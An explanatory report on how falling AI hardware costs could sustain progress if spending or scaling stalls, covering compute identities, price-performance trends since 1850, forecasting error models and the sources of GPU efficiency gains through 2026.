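# Cheaper AI hardware as a driver of progress after scaling slows

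## Why would cheaper computing matter once AI scaling slows?

Computing for artificial intelligence gets cheaper because chip makers improve their products fairly steadily and new designs occasionally add one-off gains. The falling price is easy to overlook while AI companies keep raising their budgets several-fold a year. If growth in spending stopped, or if data or research ideas ran short, cheaper computing might be one of the few things still driving AI progress, so it matters how much it could help and how soon. Such a slowdown was hypothetical as of late 2026, when AI systems were still improving quickly and computing capacity was growing fast.

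### What a budget buys

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers. Developers train it by having computers run it on enormous amounts of text and other data, compare its predictions with what actually comes next, and adjust the numbers to reduce the error. Running the trained model to produce answers or actions is called inference. Training and inference both consist almost entirely of arithmetic, which is measured in FLOPs. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is how many FLOPs a chip can do per second. Developers do this work on accelerators, which are chips built for the calculations AI needs. These include Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and a range of more specialised designs.

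Training compute is the total number of operations that go into training one model. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, puts the largest run it knows of, for xAI's model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. What a developer can afford follows from a simple identity:

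training compute = dollars spent × FLOP bought per dollar

The last term depends on price-performance, the computing speed that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys, usually measured in FLOP/s per dollar. The amount of work this speed yields is the speed multiplied by the chip's running time and by its utilisation, the share of peak speed that a real workload achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for memory or for each other. Utilisation was 30–75% at best, according to an article in the magazine Asterisk written when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model.

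As an illustration with invented round numbers, suppose an accelerator has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, training achieves 40% of that, and the chip lasts 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years. Over its lifetime it does 4 × 10²² operations. If the chip, its electricity and its share of the building cost $40,000 together, a dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP and $100 million buys 10²⁶. (To train one model in just under four months instead of three years, a developer would run 25,000 such chips and pay for only that part of their lifetimes.) If the next generation of chips does twice as much work per dollar, the same $100 million buys 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

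Hardware and money are still only part of it, because researchers also find better methods. With better software, as Epoch AI explains in an account of its capability index, developers can reach the same capability with less compute. This is algorithmic progress, and multiplying it in gives effective compute:

effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP bought per dollar × gain from algorithmic progress since a reference year

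Suppose that new methods reach the old performance with a third of the compute by the time the better chips arrive. Then 2 × 10²⁶ actual operations achieve what would have taken 6 × 10²⁶ with the old methods, and the larger figure is the effective compute. Because the three factors multiply, a tenfold gain in any one of them would, in theory, raise effective compute tenfold.

Much of the growth in AI computing has come from rising budgets. Anthropic's spending on compute has been rising about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, against $433 million in all of 2023. Total spending isn't the same as the size of the largest training runs, so we can't simply divide one growth rate by the other. But a freeze on budgets would still remove a very large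 part of the growth.

### What more compute does for a model

Developers keep paying to scale up because more compute and data have reliably improved performance over many generations of models. The usual technical measure of performance is loss, which tracks how far a model's predictions are from the real text. Asterisk reports that, under a scaling law OpenAI researchers found in 2020, ten times the compute lowers loss by about 11%. This is a power law, in which loss is proportional to compute raised to a power of roughly −0.05.

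The regularity lets planners predict what a larger run will gain, but the small exponent makes those gains expensive. If the loss of a $1 million run is set to 1.00, then with chip prices and methods fixed, spending $10 million brings the loss down to 0.89, $100 million to 0.79 and $1 billion to about 0.70. Each step costs ten times as much as the one before and reduces the loss by slightly less.

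It is much harder to predict how useful a model will be at a given loss. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki lists abilities that came with successive reductions in loss, from fluent conversation to new results in mathematics, and concedes that it was not clear beforehand which ability would appear at which level. He also expects smaller reductions to go with larger leaps in ability as loss approaches its floor, though nobody knows where that floor is. This is conjecture, but if he is right, diminishing returns in loss need not mean diminishing returns in usefulness.

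### What could slow down, and what cheaper chips would do about it

A stall is a period in which capability grows much more slowly than before because some input has stopped growing. There are several ways to get there:

- Investors may decide that a model ten times dearer than the last one won't earn its cost back, and hold budgets level.
- Developers may run out of useful new data, so that extra operations go into material the model has already absorbed.
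- Researchers may run low on ideas, in which case algorithmic progress fades.
- Factories may be unable to make enough chips, however much money buyers offer.
- Governments or companies may stop on purpose; Pachocki, for one, proposes common limits that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better.

According to one argument, AI progress would slow but not stop if spending leveled off. A developer who spends $100 million every year, after inflation, can still buy more computing each year, provided chip makers keep improving what they sell. This doesn't require investors to take bigger risks or researchers to discover new methods. The gains compound, so the same budget would eventually buy any multiple of today's compute. Cheaper computing also lets developers run more inference and more of the experiments through which researchers find better methods.

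It would slow it down a lot, though. Asterisk gave two years as the rough doubling time for GPU speed, which is a crawl next to fivefold growth every year. (Speed is not the same as speed per dollar, and the measured price trends need separate treatment.)

The more serious doubt is that compute may not be what is in short supply. A developer who has run out of good data gets less from doubling compute than the scaling law predicts. Under an agreed limit on capability, cheaper chips would let a company reach the limit for less money but not go beyond it. If investors froze budgets because larger models had stopped being more useful, cheaper hardware would improve developers' finances without making the models more useful. The case for cheaper hardware is therefore strongest where cost is the only obstacle, and whether that would be true of a real stall is an open question.

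### How large is a capability jump?

How long people would wait for the next capability jump depends on what counts as a jump. Here it means a gain about as large as the one between successive model generations. Outside estimates cited by Asterisk put GPT-4's training compute at 60 to 150 times GPT-3's, which is the main reason for using a hundredfold rise in effective compute as the measure of a full jump. A tenfold rise is the measure of a smaller one. At fivefold growth a year, training compute alone rises tenfold in about 17 months and a hundredfold in just under three years.

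The 60- to 150-fold increase used as a reference point is itself imprecise, because the estimates for GPT-4 count raw operations. If methods also improved between the two models, the increase in effective compute was larger.

Comparisons between companies show that training compute alone can be a poor guide to a model's capability. Epoch's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Epoch sets the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful, as the website Globaia explains. Grok 4, trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, scores 147. Anthropic's chief scientist Jared Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Yet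 every 2026 Claude model in the scores that Epoch AI used in September has at least 152. Better methods must account for much of that difference, and a ranking by FLOP alone would have placed most of these models below Grok 4.

Some of the improvement doesn't show up in loss either. Kaplan compared two OpenAI models on Anthropic's internal version of the index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score (137 against 149). He attributes this to reinforcement learning, a later phase of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks such as writing code. This phase can raise capability a good deal without changing the loss from the earlier phase.

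The formula also oversimplifies algorithmic progress by using one number for every size of model. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements do little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In his hypothetical example, one technique cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. If that is typical, a developer whose compute has stopped growing also loses some of the benefit of new methods, and cheaper hardware would restore part of it. The tenfold and hundredfold yardsticks are still usable for rough estimates of time, but not for predicting what a model will be able to do at the end of that time.

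### The position in late 2026

AI progress had not stalled overall by then. The highest ECI score has climbed about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Models without that feature gained 6 points a year. Epoch AI fitted the 14-point trend to data from 1 September 2026, and extending it to mid-November gives a score of about 168, with a 90% range from 164 to 174. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A result at the top of the range could mean that progress is speeding up or that one model turned out unusually well, and Bogaart and colleagues call it "just one data point". Fable 5.2 also ranked first on the separate Artificial Analysis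 Intelligence Index, with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

Differences of two or three points deserve little weight, because Epoch refits the whole index as new models and benchmarks arrive. Astra itself was at 166 in September, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A model's skills can also be uneven behind a single score. In the same entry, Astra had 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, below the 167 that Anthropic's earlier Claude Fable 5.1 had for software engineering. A rise of 14 points a year for two years is far too large for this sort of noise to explain.

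Budgets were also rising, and Bogaart and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing capacity chip makers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines the losses OpenAI published for 13 of its models from pretraining, the first phase of training, which uses a large general dataset. Loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to AI doing the research.

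GPT-4, from March 2023, had a loss of about 0.91, and o3, from April 2025, had a loss of 0.902. Over the same two years, the best ECI score rose from 126 to 147. Someone tracking only pretraining would have concluded that progress had stalled when it was rapid, which is a reason to be careful about inferring a stall from a single flat curve.

Benchmarks may overstate the models' abilities. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. The commentator Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, questions how fast time horizons are growing. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Naam argues from OpenAI's internal data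 that the horizon for real research work, at 80% success, grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than popular forecasts implied. He may well be right about the pace, but even on his reading the horizon was still growing.

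## How fast has computing become cheaper, and how far can the trend be trusted?

The amount of computing a dollar buys has grown for as long as usable records exist, at rates from a few per cent a year to more than doubling each year. For the chips that train AI models, the best estimates cluster around 30% a year, but the figure can be 20% or 50% depending on what is measured.

### The long record

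The longest series covers 253 devices and starts with clerks doing sums by hand. To compare such different machines, Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, linked several measures end to end. For early calculators he used the time needed to add numbers, for mid-century computers he used formulas combining arithmetic speed with memory, and for modern computers he used suites of test programs. His unit of computing power is the speed of a person with a pencil, who takes about seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers. Costs are adjusted for general inflation and include running costs and a yearly charge for the capital tied up in the machine.

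Chaining measures together over a trillionfold improvement could easily introduce a large cumulative error. To check, Nordhaus had a colleague time an ordinary Dell computer on a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The computer was 4.7 × 10¹¹ times as fast as a person, close to the chained index's figure of 4.1 × 10¹¹.

Between 1850 and 2006 the price of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion. Nearly all of that fall came after a break in the trend that Nordhaus dates to around 1944. Before then, computing probably improved no faster than the rest of the economy. Afterwards progress was fast but uneven. The amount of computing a dollar could buy grew about 1.6-fold a year in the decade after 1945, 1.24-fold in the decade after 1975, and 2.1-fold in the decade after 1985. A tenfold gain takes nearly 11 years at the slowest of these rates and just over three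 at the fastest. He could not pinpoint when the mid-period slowdown began or determine what caused it.

Grace (2017), writing for the research group AI Impacts, found another slowdown using GPU specifications from Wikipedia and performance records from the benchmarking site PassMark. By these two measures, computing was now taking about twelve years to become ten times cheaper, up from about four over the previous couple of decades. (AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* derives the same four-year figure for the 1980s and 1990s from an earlier version of Nordhaus's work.) Grace considered the finding tentative because her sources conflicted with each other and with older trends.

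Coyle and Hampton (2023) extended Nordhaus's approach in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, and their results support her. They matched standard benchmark results to the prices of CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. Averaged over four benchmarks, computing per dollar rose about 57% a year from 2000 to 2005, 23% a year from 2005 to 2015 and only 3% a year from 2015 to 2022. At that last rate, cheaper hardware would contribute little to AI progress if AI still ran on CPUs.

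### AI chips since 2006

GPUs improved faster. In 2022 Epoch AI merged two older collections into a set of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, and compared their peak speed with their price. It measured speed on numbers stored in 32 bits. Using fewer bits per number allows more operations per second at lower precision. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of speed per dollar gave a doubling time of 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.24 to 2.72.

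In a subset of 26 GPUs that researchers commonly used in machine learning, price-performance doubled every 2.07 years. In a subset of the GPUs that offered the most speed per dollar in each month, it doubled every 2.95 years. The machine-learning figure could easily match the overall rate, since its interval runs from 1.54 to 3.13 years. Epoch AI also suspects that laboratories became more selective buyers. The older machine-learning GPUs were average value for money and the later ones were among the best, which shortens the measured doubling time even if the hardware on sale improves no faster. Epoch AI's preferred estimate is about 2.5 years, and it regards anything below two or above three as implausible.

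Coyle and Hampton fitted Epoch AI's GPU data with a trend that could change slope at the start of 2015, and found that growth in price-performance slowed from 39% a year before then to 21% a year after. The 95% interval for the later rate is wide, from about 12% to 30%. They chose 2015 partly to space their breakpoints evenly, rather than estimating the date from the data. Still, the change in slope is statistically significant, so the 2.46-year doubling time may be an average of a faster period and a slower one rather than the current pace.

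These sources report growth in different units. Coyle and Hampton give the later rate as 8.1% a year in base-10 logarithms, which means growth of 21% a year (10^0.081 is 1.21), so the gap from 30% is smaller than it looks. Nordhaus uses natural logarithms, so his 74% a year for the decade after 1985 means a yearly factor of e^0.74, or 2.1. Every rate in the table below is an ordinary yearly multiple.

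Many of the 470 GPUs are graphics cards for home computers, which no leading developer would buy for a large training run today. A later Epoch AI series covers data-centre hardware and has a trend of about 30% a year. To get a price per GPU, Epoch AI divides the release price of Nvidia's eight-GPU DGX server by eight and adjusts for inflation with a producer price index. This price includes the server and the connections between the chips as well as the chips.

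| Series | What it covers | Computing per dollar, yearly multiple | Years to 10× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | Computers, 1985–1995 | 2.10 | 3.1 |
| Nordhaus | Computers, 1995–2006 | 1.84 | 3.8 |
| Grace | GPU peak speeds and PassMark scores, to 2017 | 1.21 | 12 |
| Epoch AI | All 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 1.33 | 8.2 |
| Epoch AI | 26 GPUs used in machine learning | 1.40 | 6.9 |
| Epoch AI | Best value in each month | 1.26 | 9.8 |
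| Coyle and Hampton | GPUs, 2006–2015 | 1.39 | 7.0 |
| Coyle and Hampton | GPUs, 2015–2022 | 1.21 | 12.3 |
| Epoch AI | Data-centre GPUs with their servers | about 1.3 | 8.8 |

### How definitions move the rate

The measured rate of improvement can depend heavily on number format. In a 2019 study for AI Impacts, which Epoch AI summarises, Bergal found that GPU price-performance doubled every 4.4 years (17% a year) for 32-bit numbers, every 3.0 years (26%) for 16-bit numbers, and every 1.8 years (47%) for 16-bit numbers on chips that multiply and add in a single step. However, the fastest figure rests on only nine data points, and Epoch AI's own 16-bit trend, from 91 GPUs, is statistically indistinguishable from its 32-bit trend.

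Switching number formats can distort a trend even when progress within each format is steady. Suppose that 32-bit speed per dollar rises 30% a year for five years, which multiplies it by 3.7, and that developers meanwhile switch to 16-bit numbers, which the hardware processes twice as fast. The computing they get per dollar has then risen 7.4-fold, or 49% a year. In the next five years the rate falls back to 30% unless they halve the number of bits again, which they can't keep doing indefinitely.

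Computing can appear to get cheaper faster or slower depending on whether the calculation uses the price of the chip or of the whole system. In a hypothetical case, an old chip costs $10,000 and its share of the server costs another $10,000. A new chip is four times as fast and costs $20,000, with the same server cost. Speed per dollar doubles for the chip alone but rises 2.7-fold for the whole system. If the new chip needed a much more expensive server, the gain would be smaller for the system than for the chip. Neither measure includes electricity or the building.

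The choice of price index matters less. If a dollar buys 26% more computing each year before any adjustment, adjusting for 3% general inflation raises the gain to about 30%. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar*, a version of Epoch AI's data updated in October 2025, uses consumer prices instead of producer prices. Our World in Data acknowledges that the right adjustment is not obvious. A consumer index reflects what else the money could have bought, which is a natural comparison for an investor deciding whether to keep funding AI.

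Nordhaus compared his results with an official US price index for computers that tries to adjust for quality. The official index fell 23% a year relative to general prices between 1969 and 2004, while his fell 50 to 58% a year, depending on the period. (These are again natural-logarithm rates.) Computing gets ten times cheaper in ten years at the official rate, and in four to four and a half years at his. The usual statistical methods value a computer by its components and features, whereas Nordhaus values it by how fast it does a job.

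Even the speed at which a processor does a job can be measured in more than one way. Coyle and Hampton used one benchmark that measures how long a processor takes to finish a single task, and another that measures throughput, the number of tasks it completes in a given time. After 2015, floating-point calculations became about 10% a year cheaper when measured by throughput, but about 15% a year more expensive when measured by time per task. Throughput is closer to what AI developers care about, because AI work splits into many parallel operations. The GPU series avoid this problem by using peak speeds from data sheets, but real workloads don't reach those speeds.

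Launch and retail prices are also a poor guide to what buyers pay in a shortage, as the rise in rental prices in 2026 showed. The series come closer to measuring what the technology offers at normal prices. For that purpose, 30% a year is a reasonable central figure for AI hardware. The post-2015 estimate makes 20% plausible too, while a claim of 50% is suspect unless it separates out changes of format.

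### From yearly rates to waiting times

Small differences in the yearly rate become large differences in the wait, because

years needed = ln(multiple wanted) ÷ ln(yearly multiple)

| Yearly multiple | Doubling | 10× | 100× | 1,000× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3.8 years | 12.6 years | 25.3 years | 37.9 years |
| 1.3 | 2.6 years | 8.8 years | 17.6 years | 26.3 years |
| 1.4 | 2.1 years | 6.8 years | 13.7 years | 20.5 years |
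| 1.5 | 1.7 years | 5.7 years | 11.4 years | 17.0 years |

These waits are for hardware gains alone, with budget and methods held fixed. With budgets also rising, training compute has been growing tenfold about every 17 months. A hundredfold hardware gain takes more than a decade longer at 1.2 times a year than at 1.4.

### How wrong could a ten-year forecast be?

Nobody should expect prices to follow a fitted line exactly. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far technologies usually stray from one. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

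log cost next year = log cost this year + drift + random shock

The drift is the average yearly change, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. Shocks are permanent in this model, so after a bad year the cost resumes its fall from the new, higher level instead of returning to its old trend line.

To forecast τ years ahead, they take today's cost and add τ times the average yearly change over the last m years. If K is the typical size (the standard deviation) of a yearly shock, the expected squared error is roughly

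K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from the shocks that will accumulate between now and the forecast date. The second comes from estimating the drift from a short record. An error in the drift repeats every year, so its contribution grows with the square of the horizon. With 15 years of data, the second term is two-thirds the size of the first when forecasting ten years ahead, and equal to it when forecasting 15 years ahead.

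Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 improving technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. They pretended to stand at each date in the past, looked only at the six most recent prices, and forecast up to 20 years ahead, more than 6,000 times in all. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they should have been. Adding a tendency for a good year to follow a good year fixed this. With θ for the strength of that tendency, the expected squared error becomes

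K² × [−2θ + (1 + 2θ(m−1)/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)] ÷ (1 + θ²)

and a value of θ = 0.63 matched the record well.

The method can be applied to AI hardware by assuming growth of 30% a year, which is a drift of 0.26 in logarithms, and a record of 15 yearly changes, the span of Epoch AI's 470 GPUs. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also improve more erratically, and their fitted relationship gives a K of about 0.2 at this drift. The middle forecast is then a 14-fold gain in price-performance over ten years, with an 80% range from about 3.4-fold to 56-fold and a 95% range from 1.6-fold to nearly 120-fold. The chance of at least a tenfold gain is about 60%, and the chance of at least a hundredfold gain is 3 or 4%.

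That range is very wide, and much of the width comes from K, whose value is taken from other technologies. If AI chips are steadier than other technologies with the same drift and K is 0.1, the 80% range narrows to between 7-fold and 28-fold. If K is 0.3, near the values for memory chips and hard disks, the range is 1.7-fold to over 110-fold.

If the drift is instead the 21% a year that Coyle and Hampton found after 2015, the middle forecast drops from 14-fold to 6.5-fold. Farmer and Lafond's data also contain such breaks in trend, so their measured errors already partly account for them. They found that progress tended to fall slightly short of forecasts at long horizons, but they had too few technologies with long records to be sure.

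### Does progress come with time or with production?

The random walk assumes that costs fall as the years pass, whatever happens to sales. Forecasters call this Moore's law, after Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubled every couple of years. Its rival is Wright's law, from a 1936 study of aircraft, under which cost falls by a constant percentage each time *cumulative production* doubles. In symbols, with all changes in logarithms:

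Moore: yearly change in cost = μ

Wright: yearly change in cost = ω × yearly change in cumulative production

If cumulative production grows at a constant rate r, then μ = ωr and the two laws make identical predictions. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, checked this against 51 products. For transistors, ω was −0.85 and r was 0.58, which multiply to −0.49, and the measured yearly change in cost was −0.50. Forecasts from the two laws nearly always missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. Wright's law did slightly better at the longest horizons, but there was little data at those horizons, and its forecasts used actual future production, which a real forecast would not have.

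So the historical record is weak evidence about which law is right, because production has usually grown too smoothly to separate them. Their predictions would diverge if production stopped growing. Suppose that chip makers have doubled their output every year, that price-performance has risen 30% a year, and that output then stays flat. At that point, all earlier years together have produced as much as the current year will. Cumulative production therefore doubles after one more year, but the next three doublings take two, four and eight years.

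After ten years of flat annual production, cumulative production is 11 times its starting level, or about three and a half doublings. Under Wright's law, price-performance rises only 2.5-fold in that decade. Under Moore's law, it rises 14-fold, just as it would have if production had kept growing. The Wright's law figure depends on how fast production grew before it flattened. If production had grown 30% a year instead of doubling, each doubling of cumulative production would have brought a larger gain, and price-performance would rise fourfold over the flat decade.

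A freeze on spending would slow price declines less than a freeze on output, since a constant budget buys more as prices fall. On the historical trend, transistors per dollar rise about 140-fold in ten years. If the number of transistors made each year stopped growing, the rise under Wright's law would be about 6-fold. If yearly revenue stopped growing instead, and prices kept following costs, output would continue to rise and the gain would be about 45-fold. Anyone using Wright's law to forecast prices during a stall therefore has to specify whether dollars, chips or transistors have stopped growing.

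There are reasons to doubt that either law describes cause and effect. Lafond and colleagues cite work by Funk and Magee on technologies that improved a good deal before anyone produced them in quantity, which is evidence against Wright's law. Lower prices may also cause higher sales, rather than the reverse. But Lafond and colleagues also cite an argument that experience goes with lower costs because it leads firms to expect a larger market and so spend more on research. If so, a freeze in sales would slow progress even if factories learned nothing from volume, starting as soon as chip makers stopped expecting growth.

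AI chips share factories and manufacturing methods with processors for phones and ordinary computers. If only AI chip sales stalled, manufacturers would still gain experience from making the other processors, so Wright's law would predict a smaller slowdown than in the flat-output example.

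## Where do the gains in AI chips come from, and how long can they last?

Whether the price-performance of AI chips can keep rising 30% a year depends on how chip makers have raised it so far. Most of the gain since 2012 came from changes in how the chips do arithmetic, and a much smaller part came from better manufacturing. Engineers can repeat some of the arithmetic changes only once or twice more.

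### A thousandfold gain in ten years

Nvidia's K20X, a 2012 GPU, had a peak speed of 3.94 trillion operations per second. About ten years later, the company's H100 reached 4,000 trillion for inference on 8-bit numbers. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), a talk by Nvidia's chief scientist to chip engineers, splits this gain into four factors. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends the comparison to the B200, which reaches 20,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers.

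| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Instructions that do more arithmetic at once | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Better manufacturing | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity (skipping zeros) | 2 | 2 |
| More silicon per GPU | – | 2 |
| Product of the factors | 1,000 | 4,800 |
| Gain in peak speed | 1,015 | 5,076 |

Multiplied together, the factors come within about 5% of the gain in speed. But they are round numbers from a company describing its own products, and the slides don't show how Dally calculated each one. The split also depends partly on which factor gets credit for a gain. Circuits for matrix arithmetic use transistors that better manufacturing supplied, so without better manufacturing, chip makers would have lost more than the factor of 2.5 credited to it.

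The thousandfold figure compares 32-bit arithmetic on the K20X with 8-bit arithmetic that skips zeros on the H100. On ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, the H100 peaks at about 1,000 trillion FLOP/s, only 250 times the K20X's speed. Some of the gain also comes from using more electricity. By Dally's figures, the B200 is 5,000 times as fast as the K20X but only 1,250 times as energy-efficient, which implies that it draws about four times as much power.

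Peak speeds also leave out gains from software. On a standard set of training tests, the H100 was up to 6.7 times as fast as its predecessor, the A100, had been two and a half years earlier. Over the same period, better software alone made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast. These are Nvidia's best cases, but a buyer who kept the old chips would still have gotten a good part of the improvement for free.

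### Getting more arithmetic out of the same circuits

A simple multiplication circuit combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so its size grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. Dally cites figures for an older manufacturing process, where multiplying 32-bit whole numbers takes 3.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and multiplying 8-bit ones takes 0.2, close to the expected sixteenfold reduction. The energy needed to store and move the numbers falls only in proportion to the number of bits. On the H100, each halving of the number of bits doubles the peak speed, and Dally credits the later step from 8 bits to 4 with another doubling.

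Only two halvings remain after that, to 2 bits and then to 1, and together they would increase speed fourfold if each doubled it. A 1-bit number has only two possible values, and rounding is already a problem at 4 bits, which allow 16. If those 16 values are evenly spaced whole numbers, 1.5 has to be rounded to 1 or 2, an error of 33%. Dally shows that spacing the values logarithmically, with gaps that widen as the numbers grow, cuts the worst error to 9%. Another technique gives each group of 16 to 64 numbers its own scale factor, so large numbers in one group don't reduce the precision of small numbers in another. These methods let developers use 4-bit numbers for more of their work, but they don't add to the two halvings that remain.

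Very small formats also help inference more than training. Nvidia rates its rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, the generation that includes the B200, as about twice as fast for inference as for training. A developer who wants a larger training run therefore can't count on all of Dally's gain.

Matrix instructions save energy by doing more arithmetic per instruction. Before a chip can do any arithmetic, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers, which takes about 30 picojoules by Dally's figures. If the instruction multiplies two 16-bit numbers and adds the result to a third, the arithmetic takes 1.5 picojoules, so 95% of the energy goes to overhead. Neural networks consist mostly of matrix multiplications, so Nvidia added instructions that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. One of these uses 110 picojoules for arithmetic and the same 30 for overhead, which lowers overhead's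 share to about 21%, or 16% in the 8-bit version.

This source of improvement is nearly exhausted. Eliminating the remaining overhead entirely would make these instructions at most 1.2 to 1.3 times as efficient.

Sparsity works because many of a model's numbers contribute little. A developer sets two out of every four numbers to zero and usually retrains the model to recover its accuracy. The chip then skips the zeros, which doubles its peak speed. A model that doesn't fit this pattern runs no faster. Keeping only one number in four could double the speed again if the model still worked well, but each further step removes more of the model.

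In his 2024 talk, Dally expected about another tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement combined. He expected a further 10- to 100-fold gain from more efficient and specialised models, which is algorithmic progress rather than better hardware. At a growth rate of 40% a year, the tenfold hardware gain would last just under seven years.

### Moving data to the arithmetic

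In Dally's figures, fetching a 32-bit number from a separate memory chip takes 640 picojoules of energy, over 170 times as much as multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers. Fetching it from a small memory next to the arithmetic circuits takes 5 picojoules. Designers therefore try to bring each number onto the chip once and use it many times before replacing it.

Engineers also try to speed up main memory, which has improved far more slowly than arithmetic. Asterisk reports that memory bandwidth, the amount of data memory can deliver per second, rose 30-fold over two decades while FLOP/s rose 90,000-fold. From this it derived a pessimistic scenario in which training compute could grow no more than threefold between 2023 and 2030. Training compute has instead kept growing about fivefold a year. Forecasts based on one bottleneck can be badly wrong because engineers concentrate on removing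 it.

High-bandwidth memory was one way around this bottleneck. Manufacturers stack memory chips beside the processor and link the stack to it with many more connections than ordinary memory has. This memory cost $120 per gigabyte in Asterisk's 2023 figures, against about $3 for ordinary memory, and taller stacks are harder to cool. Still, bandwidth rose from 3.4 terabytes per second on the H100 to 8 on the B200. Smaller number formats add to this gain, since a 4-bit number takes half the space of an 8-bit one. With both changes, memory can deliver nearly five times as many numbers per second, about matching the fivefold rise in peak speed.

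Large models run on many chips, which must constantly exchange results. Nvidia doubled the speed of the links on each GPU between these two generations, to 1.8 terabytes per second. Its network switches can also add up results from several GPUs in transit, which halves the traffic for a common step in training.

Packaging shortens some of these connections. The largest area of silicon that a manufacturer can print in one exposure is called a reticle, and the H100 is close to that size. The B200 joins two chips of about that size so closely that software treats them as one GPU. By April 2026, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, was producing packages of 5.5 reticles. It planned to produce 14-reticle packages in 2028, with room for about ten large processors and 20 memory stacks. In 2026 it was also due to start making optical links that sit inside the package, which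 it says use half the power of plug-in versions (TSMC, 2026).

Packages can keep getting larger for some years, and the savings come from moving data over shorter distances and from higher utilisation. A package with ten processors doesn't make computing ten times cheaper, because the buyer still pays for all ten.

### Speed and efficiency per chip

*The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024) reports that peak speed per chip has risen 36% a year with the number format fixed at 16 bits. Smaller formats and dedicated matrix circuits provided additional gains. As a rough check, Dally's 2023 breakdown, excluding formats and sparsity, gives a gain of 12.5 × 2.5, or about 31-fold in ten years, which is 41% a year. This should be somewhat higher than Rahman's figure because it includes the matrix instructions.

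Energy efficiency has improved about as fast. Rahman (2024) found in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* that the leading GPUs and TPUs do 40% more 16-bit arithmetic per unit of energy each year. The H100 performs about 1.4 trillion FLOP per joule. The forum essay *The pace of progress, 4 years later* gives a lower recent rate, a 2.9-fold gain over about four years, or 30% a year. But that figure comes from an AI model's reading of the data, so it is weak evidence of a slowdown.

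Efficiency is especially important when developers can't get more electricity, because then

computing speed = available power × FLOP per joule

A data centre with 100 megawatts for its chips could run H100s at a combined peak of 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. If its owner kept replacing them with the most efficient chips on sale, and efficiency kept rising 40% a year, the same electricity supply would support ten times the speed in just under seven years. The owner would still have to pay for the new chips, so a developer short of money but not of power would do better to keep old chips running for as long as their output was worth at least as much as the electricity they used.

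### How much further can transistors shrink?

A chip's circuits are made of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. Smaller transistors take less energy to switch and let designers fit more circuits in the same area. Chipmakers name each new manufacturing process after a length, such as 5 nm or 3 nm, but these names stopped matching any dimension on the chip long ago. In a 3 nm process, the gates, the parts that turn transistors on and off, are 48 nm apart, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023).

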